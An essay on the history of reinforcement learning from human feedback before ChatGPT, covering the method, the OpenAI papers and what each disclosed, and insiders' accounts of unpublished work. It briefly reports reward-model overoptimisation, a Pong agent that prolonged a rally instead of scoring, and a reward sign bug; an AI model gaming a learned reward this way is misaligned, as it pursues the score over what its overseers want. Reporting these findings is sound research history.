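# Reinforcement learning from human feedback before InstructGPT and ChatGPT: who had it, and what publication gave competitors

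## What the method is and what having it first could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. It came out of research on AI safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind, used it to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The work was done partly out of concern about misalignment, the gap between the goal a designer writes down and the behaviour the designer wants. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models in papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022. The last of these described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from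 Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the best language models. It named OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard, Meta's Llama 2-Chat and Claude, which is made by Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff.

Safety researchers published a technique that became a standard part of commercial chatbots. Their papers may have spread it, or they may have reported what the leading laboratories were already doing. If the papers spread it, safety research helped rival companies turn raw language models into products sooner than they otherwise would have. The papers matter much less if the laboratories already had the method or something nearly as good. Which is true may differ from one company to the next, and it depends a good deal on what counts as the method and what counts as having it.

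### How RLHF works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on RLHF, a pretrained model completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with the right name and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida.

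The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce those answers, token by token. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym from the human writer's. The objective also pushes the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

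Next comes the reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Labellers look at several answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number in place of text, then learns to give higher scores to the answers people chose. Writing r for the score, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

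where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, it is predicting that people will choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time. If the labeller did choose that answer, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores to shrink it. Equal scores amount to a prediction of 50%, and a gap of 3 points to one of 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

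Labellers are asked to compare answers rather than mark each one because comparisons are easier to make consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number. A single ranking also produces many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The judgements are still noisy, and their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The match with the figure in the worked example is a coincidence.

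The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's work on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Nobody labels anything at this point, because the reward model stands in for the labellers. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

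R = r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π_SFT(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_SFT(answer) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began, and β sets how strongly the term penalizes a difference between them. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so people call the whole term the KL penalty.

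Ziegler and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a value they used for summaries of news articles, if one answer scores 0.3 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^3, or about 20. In this idealised form, RLHF reweights answers that the model could already produce. Real training only approaches the ideal. In a test where the researchers knew the true reward, a sizeable gap remained after two million sampled texts, though longer training closed most of it.

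The penalty is needed because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising models with progressively weaker penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse even as the predicted scores held up, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely correlated with what people preferred. Someone rebuilding the method therefore has to find a workable amount of optimisation, which the formula does not specify.

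According to Lambert, the three-stage recipe remained standard for a few years before developers added stages and replaced parts of it. One popular replacement, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is a form of preference-based fine-tuning, a broader group of methods that use human judgements of a model's outputs. RLHF is the form that uses both a reward model and reinforcement learning.

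### Methods that people mistake for RLHF

Much of the confusion about who had RLHF, and when, comes from conflating it with simpler methods that use the same labellers and sometimes the same data. Supervised fine-tuning alone is the easiest to distinguish from RLHF, because people contribute only the examples they write.

FeedME, OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7, is harder to classify. The ratings only filter the training data. An answer rated 2 is left out and has no effect on the model, whereas in RLHF a rejected answer helps train the reward model to give similar answers lower scores. FeedME also trains the model to imitate a fixed collection of texts, while in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores.

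A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to generate several answers, score them and show the user the best. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes more computation at every use, since choosing the best of sixteen answers means generating all sixteen. Stiennon and colleagues used this to quickly test their reward models against ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, which Lambert calls the simplest form of preference optimisation. He regards this, PPO and direct preference optimization as different ways to pursue the same objective, and describes the evidence on which works best as mixed, with reinforcement learning generally ahead. A laboratory with a good reward model might therefore have had some of the benefit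 of RLHF before it had the full method.

Even close observers have missed these distinctions. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that the odd behaviour of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, was "due to RLHF". The writer had discussed this behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them objected to the claim. OpenAI then published a description of its models, which showed that text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO. Scale, which supplied some of OpenAI's labellers, makes the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

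Dating the use of RLHF in products by the name InstructGPT gives too early a date, because OpenAI used the name both for the models in the 2022 paper and for models on its commercial service that were trained differently. According to a footnote in the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the early InstructGPT models whose users supplied the prompts were trained only on demonstrations.

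However, Jan Leike, a leader of the team behind the InstructGPT paper, said in reply to a question that the top-rated outputs in the FeedME data came from a mix of previously trained models. He did not say how those models had been trained. If some had gone through RLHF, a FeedME model could have learned the resulting behavior by imitating their outputs.

### Four senses of having it

A lab can have the idea of RLHF, a working prototype, a routine it applies to its main models, or a product that depends on it. These can come years apart.

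Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind originated the idea of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. Christiano and colleagues write that "This basic approach has been considered previously", and they cite experiments from 2012 that follow the same plan on much simpler tasks.

A prototype is an experiment in which the whole loop runs and people judge that the outputs improve. It can be modest. Ziegler and colleagues had one in 2019, with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 that learned to continue stories in a cheerful tone and to summarise articles, mostly by copying sentences from them.

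Routine use requires much more: labellers on hand, software that other teams can run, and an established practice of training the laboratory's largest models this way. In the 2020 summarisation work, reinforcement learning on a model of 6.7 billion parameters took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The largest GPT-3 model that year was far larger, at 175 billion parameters.

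Use in a product means that customers interact with a model trained with RLHF. This is separate from routine use, since a company might train many internal models this way and sell none of them, or might sell a single experimental one.

The significance of the claim that OpenAI had RLHF before it published depends on which of these the claim refers to. If it refers to a prototype, it is almost trivial, because experiments come before the paper that reports them. It is more useful to know the publication lag, the time from a laboratory's first working version to the paper that describes it, and whether the laboratory put the method into routine use or a product during that time. A lag of a few months is roughly the time it takes to write a paper. Years of quiet use on the main models would be a more serious kind of internal precedence, because competitors would be reading about a method the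 laboratory had already used for years.

### What a paper can pass on

A paper can give a competitor the idea for a method, evidence that it works, or the details needed to reproduce it. A competitor may already have two of these and lack the third.

Since the idea was already in print, the 2017 paper mainly contributed evidence that it worked with modern neural networks, on harder tasks than anyone had managed with human feedback before, and with a manageable amount of human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time. Such evidence can be very useful to a company deciding where to assign its engineers, even if it already knows the idea and could work out the details. But competitors can also get some of this evidence without a paper. When a rival releases a visibly better chatbot, they can infer that something worked, even if they can't tell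 what it was.

Papers tend to leave out practical details. The loss function fits on one line, but it takes much more to explain how to get labellers to reward what the researchers care about. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers had apparently been checking summaries for copied sentences because copying was quick to check. The 2020 team responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to each labeller. It is useful for a reader to know that labellers need close supervision, but the reader still has to learn how to supervise them. This kind of practical know-how is called tacit knowledge, and people gain it mainly from others who have it or through trial and error. If this was what competitors lacked, a researcher changing jobs may have passed on more than any of the papers did.

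No single kind of evidence covers all of this. The papers give a latest possible date for each prototype and show what any reader could have learned, but they seldom record when the work began or what their authors withheld. People who took part can supply those earlier dates, but only from memory, and some of them have a stake in how the history is told. The record of deployed models shows what customers could use and when, but little about models that were never released. Other developers' papers and products show the adoption lag, the time from a paper to another developer's first documented use of the method, but a citation doesn't prove that the developer needed the paper. Experiments comparing RLHF with simpler training measure how much a company would have lost by going without it, at least for the models and tasks tested. Arguments about counterfactual impact, meaning what would have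 been different without publication, address the question most directly, but they rest on judgements about a course of events that nobody observed.

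## What was published and what each paper disclosed

### Learning from human judgements before 2017

In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent (a program that acts in some environment) and rewards it by hand while the system learns to predict those rewards. Preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people say only which of two behaviours is better, followed soon afterwards, and Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it a formal framework in 2012. Between 2011 and 2014 Riad Akrour and colleagues built systems that learned a reward function from a person's choices and then optimised it. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach. They ask a person to compare two short stretches of behaviour, a method that closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. The formula that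 turns these choices into scores comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry.

These systems worked only on small problems. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's experiments involved at most four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Akrour also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, which are quantities a programmer picks in advance, such as a distance or an angle. That assumption fails when nobody can list the quantities that matter, as is usually the case with a picture or a paragraph. Wilson also used hand-coded features in his experiments, and he simulated the human answers. TAMER used real people, but on tasks that an agent could learn quickly. In some other systems, including one for controlling an artificial limb, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to become good at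 an Atari game, so a person would have had to give feedback throughout that time.

Christiano and colleagues had a reason to stress the limits of earlier work, since they were arguing that their own was new. Even so, they conceded that the idea, the form of the question and the mathematics had already been published. Nobody had yet shown that the approach worked with deep neural networks and no hand-coded features, using no more human time than a laboratory would be willing to spend.

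### OpenAI's five papers

Most of what OpenAI disclosed about RLHF before ChatGPT is in five papers, the first written jointly with DeepMind. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied the method to whole novels, after the 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts and before InstructGPT.

| Paper | Task | Largest model trained with RLHF | Human input | Disclosed besides the method |
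|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Simulated robots, Atari games | Small purpose-built networks | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Full instructions to labellers |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Continuing stories, summarising | 774 million parameters | 5,000 judgements for style, 60,000 for summaries | Part of the code, small trained models, some labels, instructions |
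| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | All the comparisons, code for running the smaller models, excerpts from the instructions |
| Wu and colleagues, September 2021 | Summarising novels | 175 billion | About 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons | Sample summaries, labelling guidelines |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Following instructions of any kind | 175 billion | Written answers to 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | Example prompts, guidance for labellers |

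### 2017: robots and Atari games

The 2017 system ran three processes at once: an agent acted in a simulator and trained on a reward model's latest predictions, people compared pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each lasting one or two seconds, and the reward model learned from their answers. People could also call a pair a tie or decline to judge it. The reward model was a group of three networks, each fitted to a different sample of the answers, and the system sent people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. It allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

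Christiano and colleagues measured success on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human answers, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. The Atari results were uneven. In the driving game Enduro the agent did better than the standard algorithm, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but in Q*bert it never got beyond the first level. The backflip, which took 900 comparisons, had no built-in score. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels for it would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

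The reward model needed new labels throughout training. When the researchers trained it only on comparisons collected at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

A competent outside team could have rebuilt nearly all of this. Christiano and colleagues list network sizes, learning rates and labelling schedules, and they reproduce their instructions to contractors, including advice to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They don't announce a release of code or data, but the simulators and reinforcement learning algorithms were public, and anyone could collect replacement data for a few dozen dollars. A team working with a language model would have learned much less. The reward model for the robot tasks had only two layers of 64 units, and the system needed no KL penalty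 because it didn't start from a pretrained model.

Christiano and colleagues state the safety motive on the first page, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on misalignment. They present the method just as openly as a way to make reinforcement learning useful on tasks that lack a score. Three of the six authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, so DeepMind did not need the paper to learn the method.

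### 2019: several groups turn to language

Groups outside OpenAI were also trying to train language systems on human judgements. In July 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues posted work on dialogue systems that learned from implicit preferences, which are inferred from the conversation itself rather than from ratings. Two months later Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. According to Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month as Böhm's, describe the two projects as concurrent. They also list related attempts: Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had learned rewards for translation in 2018, Sanghyun Yi and colleagues had learned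 them for dialogue but then used supervised training, and Braden Hancock and colleagues had asked people what a chatbot should have said and trained it on the replies.

The KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting too far from the original, also came from outside the OpenAI team. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Jaques's 2019 paper and to a 2017 paper that based its rewards on rules of music theory. So if OpenAI had published nothing in 2019, a reader could still have found a reward function learned from human ratings, reinforcement learning on a summarising model, and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues combined these on a large pretrained model, GPT-2, with many more labels. They describe their study as broader and larger in scale than Böhm's, which they say investigated news summaries in more detail.

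Training a model to write in a particular style took little data. With 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 judgements made no visible difference.

The summaries were much less impressive than their scores. Labellers preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, yet they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The model had learned to copy, and on news articles it lifted whole sentences 98% of the time. Copying did keep it truthful. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. But the researchers had not set out to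 build a summariser that mostly copies. They blamed the quality of their data, and in particular their decision to collect labels continuously during training, which made poor labelling hard to catch in time.

The released code covers only the simpler set-up, in which every label concerns text from the original model, and it runs only on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The best summarisation results needed new labels throughout training. The instructions to labellers are a few lines long. Ziegler and colleagues say these do not fully define the task, because labellers also learned from examples the researchers had marked.

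The list of things that went wrong is probably more useful to an imitator. Sharing one network between the reward model and the language model led to overfitting, because the team had at most 60,000 labels for training the first and two million samples for training the second. Ratings from 1 to 10 drifted as the model improved. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. Notes like these made some of the team's tacit knowledge public. Scale held some of the rest, because it ran the labelling and had changed its usual quality checks to handle subjective judgements quickly. Another Scale customer could in principle have benefited from that experience.

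An outside team could therefore have reproduced the style results from the paper and the code. For summaries, it would have had most of the method and a clear warning that supervising the labellers was the hard part.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the work mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". They argued that it mattered for safety because proposed ways of supervising advanced AI depend on people and models communicating in language. For capability, they singled out dialogue, where it is hard to define a goal without the human participant. Competitors could therefore learn from the paper in 2019 that chatbots were a promising use.

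### 2020: Reddit summaries

The 2020 project fixed much of what had gone wrong in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches between rounds of training. They also changed PPO's value function, a network that estimates the reward an answer will receive. They gave it its own parameters because sharing them with the pretrained model risked damaging that model early in training.

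Most of the new effort went into training and managing the labellers. The researchers first compared summaries themselves and argued over their disagreements, then wrote instructions. New labellers went through paid training that, for some items, immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean before reading the original post, because ambiguities are hard to notice afterwards. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Researchers held office hours, made occasional video calls to settle disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. On a test set, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

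The results were much better. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 65% after a correction for length. It also summarised news articles well without training on any. However, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the project, later wrote that the Reddit summaries are often poor, and that the 2020 comparison had not compared RLHF with training on an equal number of good human-written examples. Stiennon and colleagues had said that such a test was too expensive.

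This paper let outsiders rebuild more than the other four did. It came with the complete set of comparisons, so a team could train a reward model on OpenAI's own labels without hiring labelers. The appendices give learning rates, batch sizes, the strength of the KL penalty (0.05) and the number of training episodes (one million). They also include estimates useful for planning: doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. A rival still had to write the reinforcement learning code, because the released code only runs the finished smaller models. The rival also needed a good pretrained model of its own and the computing power to train it.

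Stiennon and colleagues say they did the work partly out of longer-term concern about misaligned AI, and they expect more powerful systems to make mistakes that are subtler and more dangerous than a bad summary. They also warn that others could use the technique to make language models more persuasive and manipulative, and that automation could cost people their jobs. They do not discuss whether publication would help other developers build commercial systems sooner, although they name dialogue as a possible application.

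### 2021: whole novels

A person needs over twelve hours to read a typical novel, so judging summaries of complete books is very slow. Wu and colleagues therefore split the work into steps. A program cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined ten to thirteen of these summaries together, the model summarised the result, and the process continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers judged a single step at a time and never had to read the book. For Wu and colleagues this was the main purpose, because people will need similar help to supervise AI on tasks too large for them to check. They call such supervision a critical part of the alignment problem, and of the five papers, theirs is the most plainly organised around a safety question.

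The summaries were mediocre. Labellers read the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and their average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

Two other results mattered more to a competitor. First, Wu and colleagues trained the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, about 26 times the size of the largest model that the 2020 project had trained with RLHF. Second, they compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on written examples, using a smaller model and the same labellers for both kinds of work. Training on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as training on 10,000 examples. With twice as much data, RLHF was clearly ahead, and a comparison took about a third as long as writing an example. The results implied that, at least for summaries, a company should spend its labelling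 budget on written examples first and then on comparisons.

The method was still unreliable at full scale. The last 175-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could not say why. They had done little tuning at that size because of the compute required, and they could not rule out a bug. When they started a new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model, the resulting model tended to open summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects", so they went back to starting each round from the supervised model. OpenAI could run RLHF on its largest GPT-3 model by September 2021, but these problems suggest that the process was not yet routine.

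The paper gave outsiders the labelling guidelines, the main settings, sample summaries and a frank list of mistakes. Its main text and its appendices on training and labelling announce no release of training data or code. An outside team could have copied the procedure on a smaller scale, but to match the results it would have needed a model of GPT-3's size and about 100,000 human-written summaries and comparisons. Many of the labellers had already worked on the 2020 project, which gave OpenAI an advantage that others couldn't get from the published settings.

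### 2022: InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues changed little in the training method, which they describe as following the 2019 and 2020 papers. The big change was that InstructGPT learned from whatever people asked of it, whereas earlier models had each learned one kind of task. Among the prompts used for its reward model, about 46% asked it to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat.

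Such prompts were hard to get because the original GPT-3 did not follow plain instructions well, so people seldom gave it any. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers to invent tasks, including some based on the uses described by applicants on the waiting list for OpenAI's API (its commercial service for programmers). OpenAI trained a first set of models on written answers to prompts like these and put the models on a public test page, where users repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used for further training. The prompts for the models in the paper came mainly from these users. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each user.

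About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. OpenAI found them through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork and selected them with a screening test. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures compare InstructGPT with a model that had no fine-tuning, so they do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of training on the written answers.

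The paper also reported that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and that mixing pretraining updates into the PPO stage recovered most of the loss without making labellers like the answers less. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labellers much preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models, which did slightly worse than even OpenAI's own supervised model. These results indicated to competitors that training on free public data probably would not match InstructGPT.

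A competent team could rebuild the procedure from this paper and the 2020 one, and could hire similar labellers, perhaps through the same firms. Prompts were harder to get, even with the procedure known. OpenAI took them from users of its models, and a laboratory without a public product had to write its own or find users first.

By 2022 the safety motive for training models to follow instructions had become hard to separate from the commercial one, because paying customers wanted such models. Ouyang and colleagues call the usual training objective for language models misaligned, because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They add that this matters especially for models already used in hundreds of applications.

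### What the dates of the papers can show

Published papers show that OpenAI and DeepMind had RLHF for simulated robots and games by June 2017. OpenAI had it for language models by September 2019 and for its largest GPT-3 model by September 2021, six months before the InstructGPT paper of March 2022.

Some of the papers also contain signs of earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues list four successive rounds of reward models, the first trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on nearly 65,000. They had already trained a language model with PPO against the first reward model, so a rougher version of the whole loop was running some time before September 2020, though they give no dates for the rounds. The InstructGPT paper shows that users had a supervised version before the RLHF version existed, but not for how long.

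It is harder to establish when each system was first running, but a system can't predate its components. The 2019 experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI had described in a paper earlier that year. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that they planned to collect labels in batches. The 2020 project did this, so its system was probably not running much before September 2019. These dates suggest a publication lag of about a year or less for both systems. They are uncertain because OpenAI may have had GPT-2 for some time before describing it, and may have already started collecting labels in batches when the 2019 paper was finished.

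The clues also apply only to published systems. OpenAI's first paper on language came twenty-seven months after the paper on robots and games, and the papers do not show whether anyone at OpenAI tried the method on a language model earlier in that time without publishing the attempt.

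## What participants say happened inside OpenAI before the papers

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, has given the fullest account of the period between that paper and OpenAI's first paper on language. He later ran the team applying RLHF to language models. He wrote the account in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in reply to critics who thought that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI. Some of the events were more than seven years old by then, and he had a reason to describe the work as ordinary research that gave nobody a large advantage.

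The other witnesses have interests of their own. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, has a website that calls him the co-inventor of RLHF. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduced Christiano as the person who led the method's invention. The more important RLHF turns out to be, the more credit its inventors can claim, but they may also have to answer for more blame, so it is hard to guess how their recollections would be biased. Two interviews from 2017 and 2018 are more reliable on some points, because the speakers did not yet know what would become of the method.

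### A first post and a failed prototype

Christiano first wrote publicly about the idea in 2015. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to and many people working on alignment thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program that knows the true goal answers in place of a person. That would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei convinced him that using real people straight away would be more compelling. The experiment was meant to convince sceptics, so keeping it secret would have made little sense. OpenAI and DeepMind published it that June.

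Amodei described the work about three weeks later to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI's safety team was then Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. One of his examples of a goal too complicated to write down as a formula was holding a good dialogue, so he already had language in mind. He also said that some colleagues thought the paper showed how to do safety research on present systems, while others saw it as a piece of machine learning and could not see its relevance to more general AI. These remarks don't suggest that OpenAI was guarding the work as a commercial secret.

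The interview also shows that figures quoted in speech can be inaccurate. Amodei said that the simulated robot learned its backflip from a few hundred answers and about 30 minutes of clicking. The paper, published three weeks earlier, gives 900 comparisons and just under an hour. A witness recalling an unpublished experiment after five years could easily be less accurate.

Christiano describes an experiment that does not appear in OpenAI's papers. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later developed the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype of RLHF for language. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Transformers, the design behind every GPT model, were only just appearing. Christiano says the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, but he does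 not say what task they gave it or why it disappointed them. The language model may have been too weak, or, because this was a quick attempt by two people, they may have had a bug or stopped too early.

OpenAI published nothing about training language models on human preferences until more than two years after this prototype, but it was not holding back a method that already gave its researchers the results they wanted. In 2017 they did not think the attempt worth continuing in that form. Christiano had little reason to invent a failure, although a failure does help his argument that the method had no great commercial value at the time. A competitor who had heard about the attempt might have saved some effort, or might have given up on the approach.

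### Two years of building for language

Christiano then planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. He also hoped to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Amplification is a more ambitious scheme in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing those to AI assistants. He says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The publication dates are consistent with this for the language version. OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language came out 27 months after the robot paper. Dividing that by 2.5 gives about 11 months, which would have been May 2018, within the half-year he had planned for.

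Much of the delay came from work on language models in general. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in the middle of 2017 and is a likely candidate for Amodei's third team member. He was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important place to try the method, and he wanted to go on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. According to Christiano, the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. The 27 months are therefore a poor measure of how hard RLHF was, since a company that already knew how to train and run large language models could have skipped part of the work.

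Daniel Ziegler, who became the lead author of the 2019 paper, discussed the project while it was under way in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview published on 2 November 2018. By then he had been at OpenAI for about four months. He said that around four people were now working on natural language, an unusually large group for a safety team of six whose projects had mostly occupied about one researcher each. They were starting with simple things and did not have "anything really groundbreaking yet". The team was also hiring a software engineer for jobs such as making a website to collect training data from people.

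This is the best evidence that OpenAI had no impressive language version of RLHF in 2018. It comes from someone doing the work, who said it when few people outside the field would have cared. Still, Ziegler may have been modest, or reluctant to describe unpublished results to strangers. He could also have had a crude version of the whole loop running and not thought it groundbreaking. But he said publicly what the team was attempting, so any competitor who listened to the podcast knew the direction of the research ten months before the paper.

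### Did OpenAI scale up its models in order to use RLHF?

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company published years after the work, Amodei says that doing RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier ones were not smart enough for it. This differs from the usual account, in which OpenAI built large language models and then took a method from its safety researchers to make them easier to use.

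If Amodei is right, the wish to train AI on human judgements came first, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were partly a means to that end. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), GPT-3 prompted researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies to press for large language models of their own. OpenAI's safety team would then have influenced competitors a great deal by helping to bring GPT-3 about, even if it had never published a paper on RLHF. Christiano thinks critics have a better case against safety researchers for helping to train language models than for developing RLHF. On Amodei's account, the two are difficult to separate, because developing RLHF was part of the reason for training the models.

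Some evidence for the claim predates ChatGPT. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to, and that was strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. By her account, he thought GPT-1, from 2018, was too limited for this, so he worked with Radford to build GPT-2. The disappointing LSTM prototype is also consistent with the claim, if its weak language model was what held it back.

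"The whole reason" is still too strong. Radford had his own research programme, and GPT-1 had given him grounds to continue it. Another of Anthropic's co-founders says in the same conversation that the safety team studied scaling partly because good forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. Hao gives further motives for GPT-3. Amodei wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, and chief executive Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

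GPT-3's size also counts against the claim. The 2019 experiments worked, at least for style, on a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half as many as the largest version. GPT-3 is more than 200 times the size of that model, and nobody needed one so large to try basic RLHF. More ambitious methods may have needed a larger model. Christiano says he had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to start giving interesting results with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. RLHF was plausibly one important motive for GPT-2, at least for Amodei. For GPT-3, the claim rests mostly on his word, and he now runs a company founded on the belief that building powerful models and making them safe go together.

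### From summaries to instructions

Irving left for DeepMind around October 2019, and Christiano took over the team, which next worked on Reddit summaries. Christiano writes that the team polished the result until it "seemed to be production-ready", and that some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. If he meant the training procedure and not only the summaries, he may have been crediting the 2020 work with later success, because a year after the summaries paper the same group still had unexplained trouble with RLHF on the full-sized GPT-3.

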